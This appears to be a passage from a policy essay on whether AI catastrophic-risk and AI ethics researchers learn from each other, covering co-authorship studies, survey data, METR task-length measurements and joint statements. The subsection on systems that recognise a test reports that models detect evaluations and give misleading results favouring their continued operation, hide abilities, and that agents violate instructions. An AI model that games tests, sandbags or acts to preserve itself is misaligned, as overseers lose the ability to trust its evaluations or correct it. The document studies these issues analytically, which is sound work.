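The AI ethics camp can point to people AI has already harmed. Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Regulators have limited time, so a hearing about hypothetical machines leaves less of it for these people. Talk of AI acting on its own may also obscure who is responsible. Gebru made this point to WIRED in September 2026 (quoted in Moskovitz 2026). She said that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it decided to collapse.

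A member of the catastrophic-risk camp could fully accept Gebru's bridge analogy, because it gives a reason to blame the builder if the bridge collapses but no reason to think a collapse is unlikely. Gebru also mentioned the permits that bridge builders need, and several of the camp's best-known scientists have asked for a similar requirement, that developers prove a powerful system is safe before releasing it.

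The catastrophic-risk camp's best argument is about the size of the stakes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to the certain loss of 80 million. This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because it counts only people alive now. Regulators can also wait for evidence of bias in hiring software before correcting it, which they couldn't do with extinction.

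This argument's weakness is that it assumes a non-negligible probability of catastrophe, which the AI ethics camp disputes. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models have no understanding, let alone the ability to reason. Language models' results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad make that claim much harder to defend, but a system can be good at mathematics without being likely to kill anyone.

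### How separate the two research fields are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of how researchers received each other's work.

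Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations were between people on the same side, compared with about 50% if two equal groups mixed at random. Pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were also somewhat less connected than chance would predict. A chain of five or fewer collaborations linked 16.9% of these pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

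Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they interpret as dependence on a few critical brokers. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific people connect everyone in AI research.

The classification of authors is a bigger problem. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their field. A calculation with only two groups turns these two rates into exactly the overall 83.1%, so Roytburg and Miller apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. About half of the regular authors may therefore be less segregated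 than the headline figure implies.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of the latter from research labs' websites. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They then used these scores to sort the papers into four categories.

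| Category | Papers | How the paper treats the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total | Barely mentions it or doesn't mention it at all |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | Acknowledges it but pursues a separate agenda |
| Critical bridging | 59 | Confronts the differences and looks for common problems |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | Tries to discredit it |

Of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored, fewer than one in a hundred was confrontational, and almost twice as many were bridging. Ethics papers were more prone to confrontation and safety papers to coexistence and bridging, possibly because the ethics camp believes it is losing attention to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't detect whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on bias in credit scoring may leave out loss of control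 simply because the topic is irrelevant. Peer review also removes insults, so researchers could be more hostile than their papers suggest.

Even with these caveats, the dispute between the two fields in the press has most of the signs of high conflict, while their research literature has those of low conflict. The framework predicts little learning in either case. Calming people down would help where conflict is high, but where it is low, the two fields need a reason to read each other.

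### Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Much of the hostility depends on the idea that attention is limited, so one camp can gain it only if the other loses it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people five news headlines about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

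Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. All groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

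In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third, larger experiment, so chance is the most likely explanation.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but critics of the catastrophic-risk camp are mostly worried about what legislators, journalists and funders do. Members of the public can become more worried about everything at once, but these groups have fixed budgets of time and money, so a foundation that doubles its spending on one subject may have to cut another. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

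Members of the catastrophic-risk camp welcomed the result, but not the way Hoes presented it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as refuted, but calls her phrase "sci-fi doom" "beyond obnoxious and totally inappropriate".

Research on campaign messages gives the catastrophic-risk camp a reason to take the ethics camp's subjects more seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A campaigner can learn this tactic without changing her mind about which danger is worse.

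### Which disputes the camps could learn from

The conflict hypothesis also requires a dispute that concerns secondary beliefs on at least one side. The table applies this condition to three disputes.

| Dispute | Catastrophic-risk camp | AI ethics camp | Expected learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which danger should come first? | Policy core | Policy core | Very little |
| Should safety rules cover only models trained with a lot of computing power? | Secondary: one way to target the most dangerous systems | Close to policy core: such rules leave out hiring and policing software, and so the people it harms | Some, mainly in the catastrophic-risk camp |
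| What should companies disclose, and who should audit them? | Secondary | Secondary | The most |

Most of the public argument has been about which danger should come first, so it would probably have taught the camps little even if everyone had been polite. Gebru, Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors agreed with part of what the pause letter said about disclosure but rejected the letter's premise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

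The camps already agree that companies should disclose more and submit to audits, so they may not learn much from discussing these in general terms, but the details are more promising. Safety researchers usually test a model by attacking it to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers audit how a system treats different groups of people. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would require a model to resist such attacks and treat groups fairly at the same time. Designing one would force both camps to decide what to do when the two aims conflict. Roytburg and Miller also suggest using the safety field's methods for examining a model's internal workings in audits for bias.

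The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new professional body, aims to bring the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller presented their work as a challenge to the association, and noted that its call for papers still tended to put the two subjects in separate tracks, so people can attend such a conference for days without hearing a rival speak. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that merging the two may not be desirable, because separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry. They recommend working together on particular problems, which fits the framework's emphasis on secondary beliefs.

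### Where the hostility was directed in late 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), this resignation differed from earlier ones because important people still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. That dispute mainly set the catastrophic-risk camp against companies and the government.

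Gebru was also criticising the companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. Goodman (2026) recounts in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the interview followed a White House ceremony where President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. Many in the catastrophic-risk camp also think voluntary standards are too weak.

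The two camps therefore had a common opponent, as they did in the fight over federal preemption. But one camp accuses the companies of building something too powerful to control, while the other accuses them of exaggerating how powerful it is. Gebru still called claims of existential risk overblown and said the companies were really engaged in "regulatory capture", shaping the rules for their own benefit. On this view, a warning from Anthropic's staff might look like more advertising, though this is harder to believe if the person has just quit.

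Accelerationists have also borrowed the AI ethics camp's vocabulary. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea that human-level AI is imminent a harmful "distraction". The article points out that the AI ethics camp also favours regulation and would not gain from the catastrophic-risk camp's defeat the way accelerationists would. This gives the AI ethics camp a practical reason to moderate its attacks on the other camp, whatever it thinks of the argument about extinction.

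Anger at the industry probably hasn't replaced anger between the camps. The AI ethics camp was already blaming corporations in 2023, and the dispute between the camps continues. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, described November's midterm elections as a crushing blow to Silicon Valley and introduced an interview with Gebru by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides, which seems more accurate. Gebru and her closest allies are probably too hostile to the catastrophic-risk camp to learn much from it about extinction. That isn't true of Nelson, Raji and others who have worked alongside members of that camp, and they are the people forums are most likely to recruit.

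## Whether AI risk questions can be settled by shared evidence

Rivals who are willing to listen still need evidence that both sides accept. The data hypothesis predicts more learning where accepted numbers and theory exist, and the natural-systems hypothesis predicts more learning about nature than about society. Weible and Nohrstedt expect little cross-coalition learning on the least tractable issues, which they describe as those where people disagree even about the quality of the data. Good data may not be enough, though. Scientific information was widely available in the forest dispute that Lange studied, but few people changed their beliefs because of it.

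### Four questions, from most to least tractable

Some questions about AI risk are much easier to settle than others. The table ranks four of them.

| Question | What researchers can do | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How long a task can AI complete? | Time skilled people on a task, then give it to a model | Choosing tasks that resemble real work |
| 2. Does AI discriminate in hiring? | Submit applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name | Getting access to the system and agreeing on what is fair |
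| 3. Does AI help novices make weapons? | Give some novices AI and others only the internet | Finding harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones |
| 4. Will AI cause a catastrophe this century? | Estimate the steps that could lead to one | Checking the estimate against anything that has happened |

The hiring question ranks below the task-length question mainly because people can agree on the data and still disagree on the answer. Suppose 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another meet a job's requirements, a gap perhaps caused by earlier discrimination. Software that picks exactly the qualified applicants will choose the two groups at different rates. Some people would call this fair and others would not.

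Questions about weapons are even harder to settle with shared evidence because nobody can ethically run the real experiment. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers use AI more, it becomes harder to tell what they could have done without it, so researchers may have to rely on studies with recruited participants.

The catastrophe question comes last because there is no experiment on it. It also divides the catastrophic-risk camp from its critics more than any other question.

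### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Experts also differ in which theories they know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. But the clusters overlapped. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with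 both.

Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Another is scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this idea well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

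Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. Field asked respondents to read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no significant effect on their beliefs. The sceptics in the 2023 debate also hardly changed their views, though they spent far longer on the subject.

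The sample has problems too. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

The unfamiliarity was mutual, since the safety researchers knew less than others about some standard machine-learning methods. This is a problem of analytic compatibility, and a forum could reduce it by having each side teach the other its methods before they debate.

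### What a single probability hides

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but they haven't agreed on one for AI catastrophe. In the 2023 debate, sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while worried experts started from the species that died out after humans arrived. More data about past changes or extinct species wouldn't show which comparison is right.

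In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability makes such disagreements harder to understand because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side, so the Belief in a star is one in six. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. If we assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones we have seen, the probability is one in three.

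Lohn splits an expert's judgment into certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N). His example uses the median probabilities from the 2023 debate.

| Imagined expert | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
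| Worried expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

These two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet they agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is. They disagree about the strength of the evidence against one and about how much is unknown. The real participants probably disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe as well, but we can't tell how much because nobody asked them. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Any forum could add these two questions with little effort.

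Lohn acknowledges that the answers would still be guesses, and rivals could easily end up arguing about the formula for combining them. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula.

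### Missing records and company secrets

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk, mainly from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Participants thought that benchmarks could show whether a capability exists, but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Modelers also have no records of AI catastrophes to check their predictions against, as they do for floods.

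Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because each new uncertain quantity might be correlated with the others. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most modellers assume that the quantities are independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it.

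The workshop's most useful idea for rivals is that several imperfect models may give different estimates of damage but still produce the same ranking of safety measures. Two camps could then agree on which safeguard to fund first without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The workshop didn't test this idea on rivals. Its participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and algorithmic bias was outside its scope.

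The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but it may arrive too late. Two people can agree about the current evidence and still disagree about what to do until better evidence is available. One may want precautions until developers prove their systems safe, while the other wants proof of harm before restricting anything. This is close to a dispute over policy core beliefs, so more data may not resolve it.

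Much of the relevant evidence also belongs to companies. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning, so a sceptic has to decide whether to trust METR. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

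Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets, and protecting companies that report dangers in good faith. They also wanted an independent organisation to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation safety. These measures could help rival camps work from the same evidence if each camp trusted some of the people with access.

### Systems that recognise a test

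The natural-systems hypothesis assumes that nature mostly doesn't act strategically and that experiments on it are easier to control. Both assumptions usually hold for rivers and forests, but only the second holds for AI models.

Controlled experiments on AI are unusually easy, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail. But an AI system, unlike a river, can behave differently when it is being measured. The UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation.

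If two experts disagree about how often models recognise tests, the same result should change their estimates by very different amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic and a worried expert both see a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. They agree that a safe model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and that a dangerous one would pass 30% of the time if it didn't recognise the test. If one expert thinks a dangerous model would never recognise the test, a pass should lower that expert's estimate to 23%. Suppose the other thinks a dangerous model would recognise the test 90% of the time, and always pass when it did. By that expert's reckoning it would pass 93% of the time overall, so a pass should lower their estimate only to 48%.

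A failed test would still be informative, raising the estimate to 88% even if dangerous models usually recognise the test. Tests can therefore alarm sceptics more easily than they can reassure worried people. This is a problem for the most promising crux from the 2023 debate, which relied on worried experts becoming less worried if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by 2030. Such a finding would give less reassurance to anyone who suspects that models hide their abilities.

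A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a less serious problem for measurements of what AI can do. A model can't complete a difficult task by pretending, so recognising the test could make it look less capable than it is, but not more. The problem is greatest for questions about how a model would behave if nobody were watching, which are central to the dispute over loss of control.

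### Measurements that several camps use

METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete are the best example so far of a measurement that people with different views of AI all use. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models.

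The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The UN panel's report cites a similar doubling trend. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will transform society so quickly, welcomed METR's decision to add more creative tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

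The trend in task length is more reliable than any single estimate. METR (2026) estimated one model's task length at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

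Such measurements do change minds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revised a forecast after results from February 2026, and no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still be failing half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. This is a clear change in a secondary belief, but the researcher attributed it to test results and examples of what agents had built, not to a rival.

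Real incidents may persuade people differently than tests do, because nobody designed them. In July 2026 the UN panel reported accumulating evidence that AI agents violate instructions, as well as documented cases of criminals using AI in cyberattacks, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs. These incidents concern both the catastrophic-risk and AI ethics camps. However, participants in the risk-modelling workshop warned that incident records are often biased and rarely detailed enough to show what AI contributed. Two camps could agree that an attack happened and still disagree about whether AI made it possible.

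### The dispute over what task length implies

If the METR trend continues, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month (about 160 hours) in roughly nine months, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in just under two years. Critics dispute whether AI could do the same outside METR's tests. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the combination of task duration and success rate arbitrary.

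*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Both kinds of measurement could still be right. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a project. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee could finish in two hours, and a colleague who knew the project might need much less time.

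The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths inside companies also doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag METR's tests by only 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but more data could show whether he is right, if the companies keep publishing it.

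The gap may also depend on the type of work. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to other tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research can see this as a remaining obstacle that AI may soon overcome, while someone who expects slow progress can see it as evidence that the measured tasks leave out the hardest part of research.

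Even if experts agreed about task length, most of the catastrophe question would remain open. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses a system and how well others defend against it. A sceptic could accept that AI will soon do a year's work unaided and still expect people to keep control of it.

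## Whether consensus among selected participants shows learning

Most of the forums on AI risk ended with a text that their participants had agreed on. Participants can reach such a consensus without persuading each other or learning anything, because organisers often invite people who already agree, and people who disagree often decline.

### How selection creates agreement

Suppose 100 experts are evenly split over whether governments should ban a certain kind of AI system, and an organiser invites them all to a meeting. Supporters of the ban expect a useful discussion, and 80% of them accept. Opponents expect to be outnumbered, and only 20% accept. The attendees therefore favour the ban by 40 to 10 before anyone has spoken. A newspaper could truthfully report that 80% of the experts at the meeting wanted a ban, although only half of those invited did.

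The general rule is:

odds in the room = odds among all experts × (supporters' acceptance rate ÷ opponents' acceptance rate)

In the example, this is 1 × (80% ÷ 20%), or four to one. Selection this strong can also turn a minority into a majority. If only 30 of the 100 experts supported the ban, 24 supporters and 14 opponents would attend, and 63% of attendees would support it.

Departures have the same effect. If five of the original ten opponents decide the meeting is hopeless and leave, support rises from 80% to 89%. If nobody leaves but four opponents change their minds, it rises to 88%. Only in the second case has anyone learned anything, but an outsider can't tell the two cases apart from the percentages without also knowing who left and what each person believed at the start.

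The ten opponents who came may also be more open to persuasion than the 40 who stayed away. If five of the ten changed their minds, the organiser could say that half the opponents were won over, but those five would be only a tenth of the opponents invited.

Organisers choose which proposals to publish as well as whom to invite. If participants discuss 50 proposals and agree on 20, and the organisers publish only those 20, readers will see a document with no disagreement in it.

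Selection makes the final level of agreement poor evidence that anyone learned, but it doesn't prevent learning. The 40 supporters could learn a lot from the ten opponents if those opponents are well informed, or the opponents could learn from the supporters. Organisers can correct the imbalance by recruiting equal numbers from each side, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its 2023 debate.

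### Who does the choosing

Governments nominated the members of Bengio's advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, and mostly chose people who worked for government. Of the 31 nominees in July 2025, only three were listed with a university post. The rest were mainly officials, advisers to ministers and heads of public research bodies. Selecting members this way favours potential brokers over rivals, because a civil servant has less reason than a campaigner to defend one camp's position. The nominees were also supposed to promote the findings at home, so their public support for the report is weak evidence of what they believed.

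A convenor who picks the participants, as in the international dialogues, tends to choose people whose work he knows and respects. This helps maintain professional norms, but it leaves out opponents whose work he considers poor, and they may be the rivals he disagrees with most.

People applied to join the UN panel, and the Secretary-General then chose 40 of them. An open call can reach people whom no convenor would have thought of, but people who consider the exercise pointless don't apply.

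Refusals are the hardest filter to study because organisers rarely publish the names of people who declined. When someone is missing from a participant list, we usually can't tell whether they refused, were never invited or were too busy.

Exits are easier to date. The United States disappeared from the list of nominators for Bengio's panel between July 2025 and February 2026. Vice President Vance's speech in Paris came months earlier, so it probably wasn't the immediate cause. Richard Lindzen's reason for leaving the climate panel after one report is clearer, because he explained it himself.

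### The same names on several lists

Agreement between documents is weaker evidence of learning if the same people wrote them. We can check for this overlap by comparing four published rosters. These include the 60 people whom Bengio and colleagues list as the chair, writers and advisers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the 40 members of the United Nations panel, and the 47 people whom IDAIS lists as signatories to at least one of its first three statements.

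The fourth roster comes from the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities that came out of two conferences held by the Singapore government. The first edition is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and the second is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Each edition names more than 100 contributors, and the table counts anyone who contributed to either.

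| Two forums | Names on both rosters | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues and Singapore | At least 19 | Include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |
| Safety Report and Singapore | 10 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and six of the report's writers or scientific advisers |
| Safety Report and dialogues | 6 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Geoffrey Hinton and Elizabeth Seger |
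| Safety Report and UN panel | 3 | Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf |
| Singapore and UN panel | 2 | Bengio and Leslie Teo |
| Dialogues and UN panel | 1 | Bengio |

Bengio is the only person on all four rosters. Russell, Yao and Zhang are on three. These four are also the scientists who convened the first dialogue. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), all four signed again at the fifth.

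The count leaves out the government nominees to the International AI Safety Report. Including them would add three more people to the overlaps. One is Zeng Yi, China's nominee in July 2025, who also signed the dialogues' first three statements and contributed to the first Singapore Consensus. A government nominee can therefore still be a committed member of a camp.

The dialogues and the Singapore Consensus overlap the most. Six of the eight people who planned the first Singapore Consensus had already signed at least one of the dialogues' statements. The Consensus's support for research on loss of control therefore largely repeats the same group's view, although over 100 others commented on the drafts.

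By contrast, 35 of the UN panel's 40 members appear on none of the other rosters, even if we count India's nominee to the International AI Safety Report, who also joined the panel. The panel's report and the International AI Safety Report share a leader but have mostly different contributors, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between the dialogues and the Singapore Consensus.

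Repeat participants are useful to researchers because someone who takes part in four forums over three years has many chances to hear objections and leaves dated texts in which a change of mind could show up.

### Which camps are rarely present

All four rosters include people worried about catastrophe, but far fewer of their critics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worked on the International AI Safety Report but are on none of the other three rosters. Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who argued with Bengio and Russell at the Senate's eighth forum, are on none of the four. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is also missing from all four, as is every well-known accelerationist.

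The AI ethics camp is better represented, mainly in the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. Rumman Chowdhury, who attended the first Senate forum, also contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus. But none of the four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" is on any roster. Neither Singapore roster includes anyone from an American federal agency, although both include officials from Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea.

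These gaps matter most for claims about experts in general. The participants in the dialogues can speak with authority about what worried scientists from China and the West have in common, but they can't show that those scientists have persuaded scientists who don't share their worry, because hardly any of the latter were there.

### Telling learning from positioning

A joint statement could reflect learning or strategic positioning, where people sign for political effect. Positioning needn't be dishonest, since someone who has feared AI for ten years might sign a letter to get a minister's attention. The two explanations lead us to expect different things.

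| Test | If signers learned | If signers were positioning |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Specific commitments that the signer hadn't made before | Wording vague enough for people who disagree |
| Cost | The signer gives something up or annoys allies | Signing is free or makes the signer look good |
| Timing | Soon after the exchange or evidence that changed their mind | Just before a summit, vote or hearing |
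| Later conduct | Consistent with the statement | The same as before |

None of these tests is decisive. People who have changed their minds may still wait for a summit so that ministers notice. Rivals who have learned from each other may choose vague wording to attract more signatures.

The tests of personal sacrifice and conduct also share a weakness because lifelong believers can pass them. A scientist who has always wanted strict rules may sign even though it hurts her career, and then campaign for the rules for years. She is clearly sincere, but she hasn't learned anything. A statement is therefore evidence of learning only if the signer used to hold a different view, and of cross-coalition learning only if a rival helped to change it.

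### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

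The organisers deliberately kept the wording general. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that they wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or what to do about them. He said a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The statement did not commit its signatories to anything, so it fails the first test.

Hendrycks also gave the best evidence against learning when he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. If he was right, they already had these concerns and only made them public.

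The timing is ambiguous. The statement came out two weeks after Sam Altman had asked the Senate to regulate AI, and after he and two other signatories had met President Biden that same month, but AI policy was still in the news. An announcement titled *Statement on AI Extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* expressed the openly political hope of bringing such risks further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people consider acceptable in public debate.

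What signatories stood to lose varied. Some academics risked looking foolish to their colleagues. Executives were warning the public about their own products, which is unusual, but the warnings may also have made those products sound powerful.

The signers also differed in what they did later. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks, while OpenAI opposed it. Altman may have fully believed the statement and still thought SB 1047 was a bad law, so legislators could learn very little from a signature about which laws a signer would accept.

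### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories came from a wider range of camps than the members of most forums. They included Kate Crawford, a critic of AI's social and environmental harms; Gary Marcus, who doubts many claims about AI's abilities; Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

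The text may have attracted such a range of people because it includes a risk that each of them cares about. It mentions engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but also mass unemployment, human rights violations and the manipulation of children. Someone could sign out of concern about one of these without accepting that the others are equally serious.

The call sets a specific deadline but does not specify the red lines. The organisers list examples, including bans on mass surveillance and on AI that copies itself without permission, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them. This makes the conduct test almost useless. Pachocki's work at OpenAI could conflict with a ban on self-improving AI, but it can't easily conflict with a call for governments to decide what to ban.

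The call's timing looks like positioning, and its organisers were open about this. They published a list of diplomatic meetings at which governments could act, and suggested that the new UN panel publish a brief on the scientific consensus about red lines. Bengio and Maria Ressa, who later became the panel's co-chairs, had both signed the call. If the panel publishes such a brief, their support for it will show only that they haven't changed their minds.

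The organisers later held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six dangers, such as loss of control and threats to children, came up independently at every workshop, and they see this as a sign of possible convergence. But all six are also among the campaign's own examples, which participants had presumably read before attending a workshop on red lines, though the organisers may also have revised the examples afterwards.

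### The call to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely.

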